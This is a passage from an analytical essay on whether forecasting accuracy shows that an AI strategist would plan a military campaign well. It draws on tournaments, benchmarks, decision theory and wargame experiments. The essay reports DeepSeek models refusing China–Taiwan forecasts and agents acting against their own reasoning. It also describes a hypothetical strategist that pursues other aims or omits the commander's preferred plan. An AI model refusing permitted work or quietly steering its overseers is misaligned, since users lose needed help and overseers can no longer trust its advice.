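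Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup of about fifty questions, open to people and bots. *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports general surprise when an AI system finished in the top ten of the summer 2025 Cup. In spring 2026, a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Cup for the first time and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AIs took the top two places. In July, Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

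A Cup win is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds, because with hundreds of entrants and about fifty questions, the winner also needs luck. Only two of the ten leading humans from spring were in the top ten midway through the summer Cup. Many entrants also leave most of the questions unanswered. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of more than a thousand entrants, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who answered over three-quarters of the questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. A year earlier, the same forecaster thought AI couldn't compete with the best humans, but now thinks it is close.

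He changed his mind mostly because of how much research an AI can do. He writes that it can do analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. An army would value the same ability to read provincial newspapers and local officials' announcements in a language few of its analysts know.

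Nobody knows whether AI systems will go on to forecast much more accurately than people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence is near, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be. The results so far fit that prediction, but they would also fit a steady improvement that happens to be passing the human level this year. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, an AI strategist may forecast faster and more cheaply than a good human staff but not much more accurately.

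### Forecasts of armed conflict

A commander can't tell from a system's overall ForecastBench score how well it forecasts war. Questions from ACLED, a dataset on armed conflict, make up about a tenth of the score, because ACLED is one of five sources of dataset questions, which together count for half. A system could lose to the superforecasters by 0.09 on ACLED's questions and still tie with them overall if it beat them by 0.01 on everything else.

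Even a separate score for ACLED's questions would mean little without a baseline. One ForecastBench template asks whether a country will have more than ten times its usual monthly number of battles, riots or similar events. The answer is almost always no, so a system that always answered no would get a nearly perfect score. For questions about ordinary rises and falls, a system can do well by noticing that an unusually violent month is often followed by a more typical one. This pattern is useful, but a simple spreadsheet formula can apply it too.

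Political scientists have used statistical models to forecast armed conflict for years, and they take simple baselines seriously. In the VIEWS prediction challenge (Hegre et al.), research teams had to give a probability distribution for each country's monthly deaths in state-based conflicts from July 2024 to June 2025. One baseline treated each of a country's last 12 monthly death tolls as equally likely to recur. This baseline is hard to beat in a long war, because the next month's toll usually resembles one of the previous 12.

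The baseline fails when a war begins in a peaceful country, but a one-year contest will rarely show this. Suppose the country has a 1% chance each month of a war that kills 3,000 people in its first month. The baseline forecasts zero deaths, so in every month without a war it scores better than a model that correctly gives war a 1% chance. If war comes, the baseline's penalty is 3,000 deaths and the model's is hardly better, at 2,940. That one month may outweigh the scores for all the peaceful countries together.

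The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call the outbreak of war in a previously peaceful country the hard problem of conflict prediction. Recent violence is a good predictor of further violence, but these countries have had none. Mueller and Rauh looked for earlier signs in the topics of millions of newspaper articles. That is a reason to hope language models will help, since they are good at reading news.

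Direct tests of how well language models forecast armed conflict are hard to interpret. *Do LLMs Know Conflict?* (Nemkova and colleagues, 2025) had models forecast escalation and deaths in the Horn of Africa and the Middle East, sometimes from memory alone and sometimes with event data and news reports. The test covered 2020 to 2024, so a model trained on text from those years may have been remembering some of the outcomes.

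The general tests of language models contain little about war. The politics questions in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* included one about when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would debate. The paper also included questions about relations between China and Taiwan, but two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused to answer nine of them because of censorship in the company's official service. If a tester leaves refusals out of the average, an AI strategist can have a good record even if it refuses to forecast the war its commander fears most. ForecastBench treats a missing forecast as 50%, and an army could do the same.

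### The standard set by intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts, who forecast wars and crises for a living, are a closer comparison for an AI strategist than superforecasters, because the strategist would work beside them. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a Canadian strategic intelligence unit. Both calibration and discrimination were very good, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

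The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. When they called an event likely, it happened more often than their probabilities implied, especially if the forecast was difficult or important to policymakers. They may have been cautious to protect themselves where a mistake would be most embarrassing. Mandel and Barnes were able to correct much of the underconfidence by adjusting the probabilities afterwards.

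The Canadian analysts did far better than Tetlock's 280 experts, but some of the difference may come from the questions. Tetlock's experts answered a researcher's questions, whereas the Canadian forecasts came from the analysts' own reports, which may mainly cover what the analysts felt able to judge. Comparing an AI strategist's ForecastBench score with the Canadian score therefore can't show which forecaster is better. To find out, an army would need to have both answer the same questions using the same secret reports, which it could start doing at any time.

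### Whether skill on small events carries over to large ones

An army will judge the strategist mainly on frequent, small events, but it needs the strategist most when something rare and large may happen. There is some reason to expect the skill to carry over, because starting from how often similar events have happened, revising forecasts sensibly and not overstating confidence should help in forecasting an invasion as well as an election.

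One of those habits, giving extra weight to the status quo, can also be a weakness. Metaculus instructs its own bots to do this because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for a tournament in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no. But a bot that follows it will also tend to be late in predicting a surprise attack, and this will hardly affect its average score.

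According to Dominus, about half of the market questions on ForecastBench have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. The crowd is already nearly certain of the answers to these questions, so they give a forecaster little chance to show independent judgement.

Evidence from human forecasters is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from a tournament that began in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters, who had earned their title on more ordinary questions, kept pace with the experts in these fields but had no visible advantage over them. However, 38 questions are too few to rule out a modest difference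 either way.

Forecasters with good general records have been poor at predicting AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematical problems, that year. But these mistakes are closely related, and some experts regard them as one large miss repeated several times. The usual method of starting from the historical rate may work badly when that rate is changing. Forecasters could fail in the same way in a war where a new weapon suddenly made old loss rates irrelevant.

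Accuracy can vary widely even within one war, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows. On 11 February the US government warned publicly that Russia could invade at any time. *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* reports that Metaculus users correctly anticipated the date two weeks early, at about the time of that warning. They may have deserved credit mainly for believing it, which many people did not. France's most senior officer, General Thierry Burkhard, told Le Monde that the Americans had been right, while French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would be so damaging to Russia that it would choose another option.

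The Americans were much less accurate about what would happen next. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Kyiv held, and by early April Russian troops had withdrawn from the area around it. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March that he had wrongly doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight. The French had wrongly expected Russia not to invade, partly because they correctly judged how much an invasion would hurt it.

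None of these officials was answering a scored question, but suppose two intelligence services had been. The first gave the invasion a 90% chance and, once it began, gave the fall of Kyiv within a month 80%. The second gave each event 20%. Their average Brier scores would be 0.325 and 0.34, so a commander who saw only the averages would think the services were about equally good. But the first would have given better advice on whether to evacuate an embassy, and the second on whether weapons sent to Kyiv would arrive in time to be used.

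An AI strategist's forecasts may be just as uneven. Reading troop movements, judging a ruler's intentions and estimating an army's morale depend on different evidence, and skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at another. An army could score each skill separately, but each score would then be based on fewer independent wars.

### Why tests on past wars can mislead

Large wars are rare, so developers have few chances to test an AI strategist on new ones. They could score it on a past war in an afternoon, but it may already know the outcome. Any current model has read about when Russia invaded Ukraine and whether Kyiv fell, for example. Telling a model to forget doesn't work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured a 52% gap in Brier score when researchers asked language models to pretend they did not know what had happened. Changing the names of the countries may not help either, if the model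 recognises the war from its geography or weapons.

Testers can limit the questions to events that happened after the model's training data ends, but the model can still find the answers through search, as happened in the AIA Forecaster's tests. A news site may update an old article without changing its date, and a search engine may give the wrong date for a page.

The choice of questions can also reveal their answers, as Daniel Paleka and colleagues explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects questions that already have answers, and one asks whether two countries will sign a peace treaty before 2030. It can only have resolved early if they signed, so the answer must be yes. If a tester writes questions from later news reports, an oddly specific question about a bridge may be included because something happened there.

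These problems have already led to a doubtful claim of superhuman forecasting. In September 2024, researchers at the non-profit Center for AI Safety tested a system on 177 past Metaculus questions and reported a Brier score of 0.093, against 0.095 for the human crowd. The system beat the crowd only after the researchers statistically adjusted its probabilities, and they did not adjust the crowd's. Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier AI forecaster, tested the system on other questions and did not find the same advantage. He and other critics suspected that its searches had returned some information from after the forecast dates.

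Leakage can be avoided. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* used news collected for 130 questions on the day each question opened, so later edits could not get in. The models did about as well on these as on 334 questions whose news came from a search made afterwards. An army could save its intelligence reports in the same way, but it could use them to test only models trained before the events, which would usually be older than the model it wanted to buy.

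Even a test without leaks can overstate a system's skill if its developer runs it repeatedly. The Hindustan Times describes how start-ups give their bots a snapshot of old information, see how they do, change the instructions and run the same questions again. This is a sensible way to improve a bot, but if a developer tries 50 versions and reports the best one, part of that version's score is luck, and the bot will probably do worse on new questions.

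A commander should therefore count only forecasts that the strategist recorded before the outcome was known, and should score it on every question it was asked. Old wars are still useful for ruling out weak systems. Leaked answers usually make a strategist look better than it is, so one that forecasts badly even with them is unlikely to do well in a war whose outcome nobody knows.

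## Why an accurate forecaster may still plan badly

An AI strategist could have an excellent record on hundreds of questions about wars and still plan badly, because forecasting is only one part of planning.

### What a planner needs besides good forecasts

In decision theory, a planner should choose the action with the highest expected value. For an action $a$, this is

$$
\sum_o P(o\text{ if the army does }a)\times V(o),
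$$

where $o$ stands for each possible outcome, $P$ is its probability if the army takes the action, and $V$ is how good the outcome would be. To use the formula, a strategist needs a list of actions that includes a good one, accurate probabilities for the results of each, and a sound ranking of the outcomes. It must then act on the answer. Ordinary scored forecasts test only the probabilities, and only for the course that events actually take.

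A strategist can judge every plan it considers correctly and still never think of the right one. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) describes such a failure in PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. The robot's planner tries many sequences of movements in its model of the world and keeps the most promising. In one run, the model correctly predicted that the chosen plan would fail and that a known solution would work, but the search never found a plan as good as that solution. Similarly, a strategist could correctly give an attack on the besieged port a 20% chance of succeeding but never consider an airlift.

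The formula uses interventional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if someone deliberately takes a given action. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event given that another event is observed, and the two can be very different. Suppose an army escorts its convoys on a dangerous road, where the enemy attacks 30% of them, and sends the rest unescorted along a quiet road, where the enemy attacks 10%. A forecaster who knows only whether a convoy has an escort should say 30% for escorted convoys and 10% for the others, and will be perfectly calibrated. A planner who mistook these forecasts for the effect of escorting would remove the escorts. If escorts halve the risk, the enemy would then attack 60% of the convoys on the dangerous road.

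Planners also have to decide how much to risk. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* makes this point about prediction markets, where a trader must choose the size of a bet as well as forecast the event. A general who correctly gives an attack a 60% chance of success still has to decide whether to commit one brigade or the whole reserve.

Finally, language models sometimes reason correctly but make decisions that don't follow from their reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had small and medium-sized Google models look for the button with the highest reward among several. The models' reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even then they pressed the best button they had found so far 64% of the time, often leaving others untried. Further training narrowed this gap. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026)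 examined 653 errors by an AI agent that had to estimate its chances and apply a stated rule. In a third of them, the estimates were plausible and the agent had stated the rule correctly, but its decision didn't follow from them. When the researchers told it to apply the rule mechanically, 96% of the remaining errors of this kind were too cautious.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples from a maze in which a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. A leading AI system would probably do better in such a simple maze. But a forecasting score would miss this kind of failure however often it happened, because the score covers only what the system reports.

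### Why a better score should mean better decisions

There is a good mathematical reason to expect accurate forecasts to improve decisions. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) establishes a link between proper scores and the losses from bad decisions. For the Brier score, the link takes only a few lines to derive.

Suppose a commander has to decide whether to evacuate a supply depot before a possible raid. The army's loss is 1 if a raid takes the supplies and $c$ if the commander evacuates them, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. The commander should evacuate if the chance of a raid is above $c$. Evacuating when no raid comes wastes $c$. Failing to evacuate before a raid wastes $1-c$, because the army loses 1 instead of $c$.

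Now suppose the commander trusts a forecast of $q$, and that $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the raid happens, the commander will have made a mistake whenever $c$ was above $q$. If it doesn't, the mistakes are the cases where $c$ was below $q$. The average waste is therefore

$$
\int_q^1(1-c)\,dc=\frac{(1-q)^2}{2}\quad\text{after a raid,}\qquad
\int_0^q c\,dc=\frac{q^2}{2}\quad\text{otherwise.}
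$$

In each case, the Brier score is exactly twice the average loss from decisions like this one. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses the same costs but leaves out the factor of two, which *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) includes. The factor makes no difference when comparing forecasters.

A forecaster with a better expected Brier score will therefore save an army more, on average, if commanders face many such decisions with evenly spread costs and act on the forecasts. Much of a staff's work consists of such decisions, including when to put troops on alert or close a road. This is the best argument for treating a forecasting record as evidence about planning.

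But a better average doesn't guarantee a better choice in a particular case. A wrong forecast leads to a wrong decision only if the threshold $c$ lies between the forecast and the true probability. Suppose the true chance of a raid is 30% and $c$ is 0.25, so the commander should evacuate the supplies. One forecaster says 60% and the other says 24%. The second is far more accurate, since its error adds 0.0036 to its expected Brier score, compared with 0.09 for the first. But a commander who followed the second forecast would leave the supplies in place, because 24% is below $c$.

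Flores and colleagues discuss a similar objection from medicine, that the Brier score counts thresholds no doctor would use. They respond with a version of the score that covers only a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. A forecaster can still do well over that range as a whole but badly at the one threshold the commander faces.

The derivation also assumes that the decision doesn't change the chance of the event. Evacuating a depot protects the supplies without making a raid more or less likely, provided the enemy doesn't notice, but a campaign plan is meant to change what happens. The mathematical link between accurate forecasts and good decisions is therefore much stronger for precautions against the enemy than for plans to defeat it.

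### Two forecasters choose between two plans

A much better forecaster can still choose the worse plan. In an invented example, forecasters X and Y each answer 20 questions, two of which are about whether plans A and B would succeed if the army tried them. The army wants only success, and the plans cost the same.

| | True chance | Forecaster X | Forecaster Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A succeeds | 60% | 70% | 52% |
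| Plan B succeeds | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| Error on each of the other 18 questions | | 10 points | 2 points |
| Average excess Brier score | | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| Plan chosen | | A | B |

The excess Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the true chance. X is wrong by 0.10 every time, so its average excess is 0.01. Y's is

$$
\frac{18\times0.02^2+0.08^2+0.05^2}{20}\approx0.0008.
$$

Y's excess is about one-twelfth of X's, yet Y chooses a plan that is ten percentage points less likely to succeed. Y also forecasts the two plans themselves more accurately, with an average excess of 0.0045 against X's 0.01. Y chooses wrongly because it underrates A and overrates B by a total of 13 points, more than the ten points that separate them. X's errors are larger, but they happen to favor A, the better plan.

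If both errors were under five points, half the gap between the plans, Y would be sure to choose correctly. With 20 questions, an average score guarantees the correct choice only if the average excess is below 0.00025. With 1,000 questions the limit falls to 0.000005, because the two plans make up a much smaller part of the average. No army could measure a difference that small, since it never learns the true chances.

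The example is deliberately unfavourable to Y. If the errors on the two plans were independent and normally distributed, a forecaster with a typical error (standard deviation) of ten points would choose the worse plan about 24% of the time. That rate would fall to about 8% with a typical error of five points, and to almost zero with two. Greater accuracy therefore helps a strategist plan, as long as the strategist is about as accurate on its own plans as on everything else.

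An AI strategist that forecasts accurately may still misjudge its own plans. A new plan has no historical success rate to start from, and the enemy will react to it. Choosing between plans adds another problem, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten plans each have a 50% chance of success and the strategist's estimates have a typical error of ten points. The plan that looks best will seem to have about a 65% chance, because the strategist tends to pick a plan it has overrated. *Search or Scoring?* describes a robot that had to open a door. Its model predicted a score of 0.79 for the chosen plan, where lower is better, but the actual score was 1.67 and the door opened much less than predicted.

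One remedy is to combine ratings from several models. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, used three separately trained versions of a model to rate each plan, then chose the plan with the best average rating after a penalty for disagreement. This produced better choices than using a single version in 12 of 18 set-ups. On one version of PushT, the success rate rose from 89.6% to 92.0%. This gives some support to Hill and Blair's proposal to run several AIs on the same problem, though mistakes that all the AIs share would remain.

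### What a good planner must know about the world

Good planning does require some ability to predict. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an idealised agent that can pursue many different goals. The agent's world has a finite number of situations, each reachable from any other. The agent always knows which situation it is in, and the probability that an action leads from one situation to another never changes. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

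The theorem states that anyone who can watch the agent's choices can work out the probability $P$ that a given action in a given situation leads to any other situation. The error is at most

$$
\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.
$$

If an agent's chance of achieving goals of up to 51 steps is at least 90% of the best possible chance, it must contain estimates of how likely events are. For an event with even odds, the estimate must be accurate to within about 11 percentage points. With goals of up to 5,001 steps, that margin falls to about one point.

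The proof works by giving the agent a choice of bets. Suppose someone wants to know how often a truck gets across a damaged bridge. They give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: turn left first and then have at most 50 out of 100 crossings succeed, or turn right first and then have more than 50 succeed. A capable agent chooses the turn paired with the more likely result. They can estimate the chance of a successful crossing by repeating this with other numbers and finding where the agent switches direction. Richens and colleagues also prove that such estimates can't be obtained from an agent that pursues only immediate results, so the theorem applies only to agents that plan several steps ahead.

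The theorem supports the inference that an AI strategist that planned well across a wide range of long campaigns would have to contain good estimates of what its actions lead to. The proposal to score forecasts depends on the opposite inference, that a system that predicts well will also plan well, and the theorem doesn't provide it. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could learn a good model of the world and still fail because of errors in planning.

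They also say that an accurate world model, one that predicts the results of every action in every situation, is enough in principle to work out a good course of action for any well-defined objective. A supporter of the proposal can fairly reply that a strategist with such a model would need only a good search method and enough computing power. But questions about what will happen in current wars test only a small part of that model.

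Under the theorem, a poor forecasting record isn't conclusive evidence of bad planning either. The theorem derives the estimates from the agent's choices, and the agent might be unable to state them as probabilities. It also allows large relative errors about rare events, so an agent could satisfy its conditions while knowing little about the chance of a surprise attack.

A real war also breaks several of the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything. Cifuentes notes that the result might no longer hold if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, as armies usually must. Neither version includes an enemy that learns and changes its behaviour.

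### When better predictions don't lead to better choices

In model-based reinforcement learning, an AI system learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do. Developers usually train the predictor for accuracy and expect better choices to follow. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) showed that more accurate predictions don't always lead to better choices, and named this problem objective mismatch.

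In one experiment, researchers deliberately altered a small part of the prediction model used to control a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. The change was meant to make the cart perform worse, with a large penalty if the model's predictions became less accurate on test data. The cart's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the predictions became slightly more accurate. Two models can therefore have nearly the same accuracy and very different results. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident, since the researchers were looking for a harmful change.

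They also compared 1,000 prediction models for the cart and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. Higher accuracy on data from expert performances tended to go with higher rewards, but accuracy across the full range of situations had no clear relationship with reward. This is a reason for an army to give most weight to questions about what it would encounter in carrying out a plan, such as whether the port's berths will be usable, and less to questions about the rest of the world.

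There is also a theoretical guarantee that favours accurate models. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, review a result that can be written as

$$
|\text{predicted value}-\text{true value}|\le C\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}+2\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}}\right).
$$

The left side is the model's error in estimating a plan's value. On the right, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the model's error in situations like those it learned from, and $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ measures how much the plan departs from the behaviour that produced its training data. $C$ depends on the size of the rewards and how much weight the system gives to the distant future. Better predictions therefore give a tighter guarantee for familiar plans. For a plan like Grant's at Vicksburg, which broke with normal military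 practice, $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ would be large, and the formula would guarantee little even if the model had predicted ordinary operations perfectly.

Lu and colleagues measured how often better predictions lead to better choices. They gave each model the same 128 candidate plans for a simulated robot and then ran every plan, so they knew which one was best. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 set-ups but significantly improved the choices in only seven. In a task with a cube, the error fell by 23% and the model changed its choice 80% of the time. Only 13% of the choices improved, while 16% got worse and the rest made no difference.

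*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains this by separating errors that affect all plans equally from errors that affect some more than others. If a strategist overestimates its army's morale and this adds ten points to every attack plan's chance of success, it will still choose the right one, although it might attack when it should have negotiated. Only errors that differ between plans can change their order. Shared error was the larger part in 14 of the paper's 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the errors that differed between plans improved the ranking more than correcting only the shared error.

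Still, across Lu and colleagues' 18 set-ups, larger reductions in prediction error tended to go with larger improvements in the choice of plan, with a rank correlation of 0.61. The correlation was 0.82 for the part of the error that can change how the plans rank. An army can't measure that part directly, because it would have to know how the plans it rejected would have turned out.

Short-range accuracy may be a particularly poor guide to planning ability. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three models of a simulated two-room world, and the one with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst at reaching distant goals. Three models are too few to establish why, and they differed in how much of the past they used. Still, the result is a reason for caution when an army has scored its strategist mostly on forecasts of the next few weeks. None of these robots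 faced an opponent, so games and wargames would be closer tests.

### Accuracy and aims

Even a strategist that predicts perfectly and always acts on its predictions could recommend terrible plans if it had the wrong goals. Suppose two strategists agree that a bombardment has a 70% chance of opening a port and would kill 5,000 civilians, while a slower advance has a 60% chance and would kill 500. One strategist's only goal is to open the port, so it recommends the bombardment. The other also aims to limit civilian deaths, so it recommends the advance. The two will receive the same scores despite recommending different plans, because their forecasts are identical.

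In the expected-value formula, forecasts test $P$, while $V$ depends on the strategist's aims. Richens and colleagues likewise describe planning as combining a model of the world with a goal to decide what to do. An accurate model can serve any goal, so better forecasting would make a strategist with bad aims more effective at pursuing them. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards honest probabilities regardless of how the strategist uses them.

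The army could learn more about a strategist's aims by comparing its forecasts with its recommendations. A strategist that repeatedly recommended plans that, by its own forecasts, would serve the army's stated purpose less well than the alternatives would be pursuing some other aim or failing to act on what it knew. Richens and colleagues note that an agent's goal can't be fully determined from its best course of action in a single situation, so the army would need to make this comparison across many different cases.

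Alternatively, the commander could ask the strategist only for plans and probabilities, and leave the staff to decide which outcomes are worth pursuing. A good forecasting record would then be more useful, because people would supply the aims. But the strategist would still decide which plans to list and which consequences to mention, and it could leave out the plan the commander would have preferred.

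## Experiments that measured both prediction and performance

Lambert, Lu and their colleagues tested simulated robots that had no opponent. A few experiments with opponents have measured both how well people or AI systems predicted events and how well they then performed. These experiments give some support to the idea that better predictors perform better, but there are striking exceptions, and researchers have compared very few predictors.

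### Software against a human staff

In 2005 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tested software for predicting what enemy fighters in a city would do next. The programme was called RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making). *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments that compared the software with a staff of four experienced people, two for operations and two for intelligence.

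Each battle was a computer wargame that lasted about two hours. The commander had 18 teams of four soldiers and five armoured vehicles, with a mission such as defending buildings or rescuing a downed aircrew. Five experienced wargamers played the enemy and could move their 20 small teams however they liked. The same commander fought each battle twice, several days apart, once with the software and once with the staff, in varying order. The enemy players didn't know which they were facing, and in interviews afterwards they could not tell.

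The game paused every 15 minutes so that the commander could get new predictions for the next half-hour. One part of the software estimated the mood and goals of enemy teams from their behaviour. Another searched through moves and countermoves to predict the enemy's likely routes and recommend routes for the commander's own teams. A third looked for feints.

The software was clearly better than the staff at predicting where enemy teams would be; the staff's errors were twice as large on average. The software and the staff identified much the same demoralised enemy teams, but the software did it 10 to 15 minutes sooner. In one battle it labelled a team on the commander's flank as cowardly. He decided not to reinforce the flank and kept advancing, and the team never attacked. The enemy also tried nine feints. The software detected four and the staff three, too small a difference to mean much.

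The commanders' results improved much less than the predictions did. Their scores depended on progress with the mission, enemy losses, and how well they avoided friendly and civilian casualties. In the nine pairs of battles in the second experiment, commanders averaged 75.5 with the software and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott give the statistical significance as 81%, which presumably means that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 19% of the time. Across both experiments, commanders scored higher with the software in 11 of 18 pairs. If the software and the staff were equally good, this would happen in 11 or more pairs about 24% of the time.

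Eighteen pairs were too few for a conclusive result. If the standard deviation of 10 points that Ownby and Kott report applies to the differences within pairs, the experiment would have needed about 60 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage of 3.2 points.

Even a clear win would not have shown that better predictions caused it, because commanders using the software also had to follow its general recommendations. Those recommendations may have produced some of the improvement, and the commanders said the suggested moves helped them with timing. A better test would have included a third set of battles in which the commander saw the predictions without the recommendations.

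The battles were also easier to predict than real ones because both sides knew where all the forces were. The researchers discarded a few pairs because something had compromised the comparison. They were assessing their own programme, since Kott worked for DARPA and Ownby for a contractor.

Kott and Ownby (2005), in *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations*, planned to count wrong predictions, including actions that the software predicted but the enemy never took and enemy actions that it failed to predict. They reported a narrower measure instead, a sample of distance errors. Distance is a sensible measure for a predicted location, but it doesn't test whether the software accurately estimated the uncertainty of its predictions, as a proper scoring rule would.

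For the next phase, DARPA planned harder tests in which commanders would start with only about a quarter of the information about where forces were, and active-duty soldiers would act as the staff. The researchers would also try to find out why the software did better. According to *Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID)*, a Wikipedia draft that editors have not accepted, the programme ended in 2008 and commanders won a higher percentage of battles with the software than with a staff. The draft gives no figures, so it adds little to the results from 2005.

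An earlier planning program shows why the outcome of a battle is a better measure of a plan than an expert's opinion. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes CADET, which turned a commander's outline of a brigade attack into a detailed schedule. Nine officers graded CADET's plans and plans by Army officers without knowing which were which. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the officers' plans 4.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each CADET plan took less than half an hour of a person's time, compared with about 16 hours for a human staff.

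CADET only applied stored rules about how an enemy might react to each action, and a person had already chosen the strategy. The judges still thought that its plans anticipated the enemy several moves ahead. A plan can therefore seem to show foresight when the planner has none. The same could be true of the answers that earned AI models a pass in the US Army War College's oral examination.

### Three language models in nuclear crises

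*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested forecasting and strategy together at a much higher level of command. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers in crises. All three companies have since released newer models.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action that could differ from it. The model had to explain any difference between its forecast and its own action. Both sides moved at the same time, so a model couldn't wait to see the opponent's move before choosing its own.

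Payne gave every action a number that the models did not see. Returning to the starting line was 0, major conventional operations were 80, limited nuclear use was 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. A forecast's error was the distance between the predicted and actual numbers. A side won by taking enough territory for a knockout or by being ahead when the game ended.

Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could last up to 40. The table excludes the self-play games.

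| Model | Average forecast error | Open-ended games (won–lost) | Games with a deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

These errors probably cover the whole tournament, as an appendix to Payne's paper states. The appendix counts about 650 forecasts, close to the 658 that two players would produce by making one forecast each on all 329 turns. The main text instead gives the errors as results from the open-ended games. If that is right, the second-best forecaster in those games lost all of them, and the worst won one.

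Across the whole tournament, the more accurate models won more games, but with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. They also no longer match when open-ended games and games with a deadline are counted separately. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when they are reversed. With the same error figures used throughout, the rank correlation between accuracy and wins is 1 for all games, 0.5 for open-ended games and −0.5 for games with a deadline.

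GPT-5.2's record changed most. It lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. If its six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, it would have lost all four open-ended games only about 3% of the time. The deadlines were part of different crisis scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story around it. No one could have predicted the difference in GPT-5.2's results from a single forecasting score.

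The average error also doesn't show whether a model's forecasts were too high or too low, which matters to a commander worried about surprise attacks. GPT-5.2's average error was only 12 points larger than Claude's, but it underestimated its opponents' next actions by 43 points on average, while Claude overestimated them by six. GPT-5.2's forecasts were too low by at least 200 points 11% of the time, compared with 6% for Claude.

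The numbering of the actions also affects the averages. Major conventional operations and the first nuclear signals are only 45 points apart, although that step brings nuclear weapons into the crisis, while an expanded nuclear campaign and a final nuclear warning are 225 points apart. Different numbers would change the gaps between the models and might change their order. Gemini also had deadlines in ten of its 14 games, including the one against itself, while Claude had them in six, and opponents may have been harder to predict in games with deadlines.

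Winning depended on what the models were willing to do as well as on how well they forecast. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually avoided escalation and tried to limit casualties, and its opponents took territory from it. Under Payne's rules this was a defeat, but many people would think a real government had chosen well if it gave up a province to avoid a nuclear war. GPT-5.2's record in those games may therefore reflect different aims more than poor planning.

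### How accurate forecasters missed the decisive move

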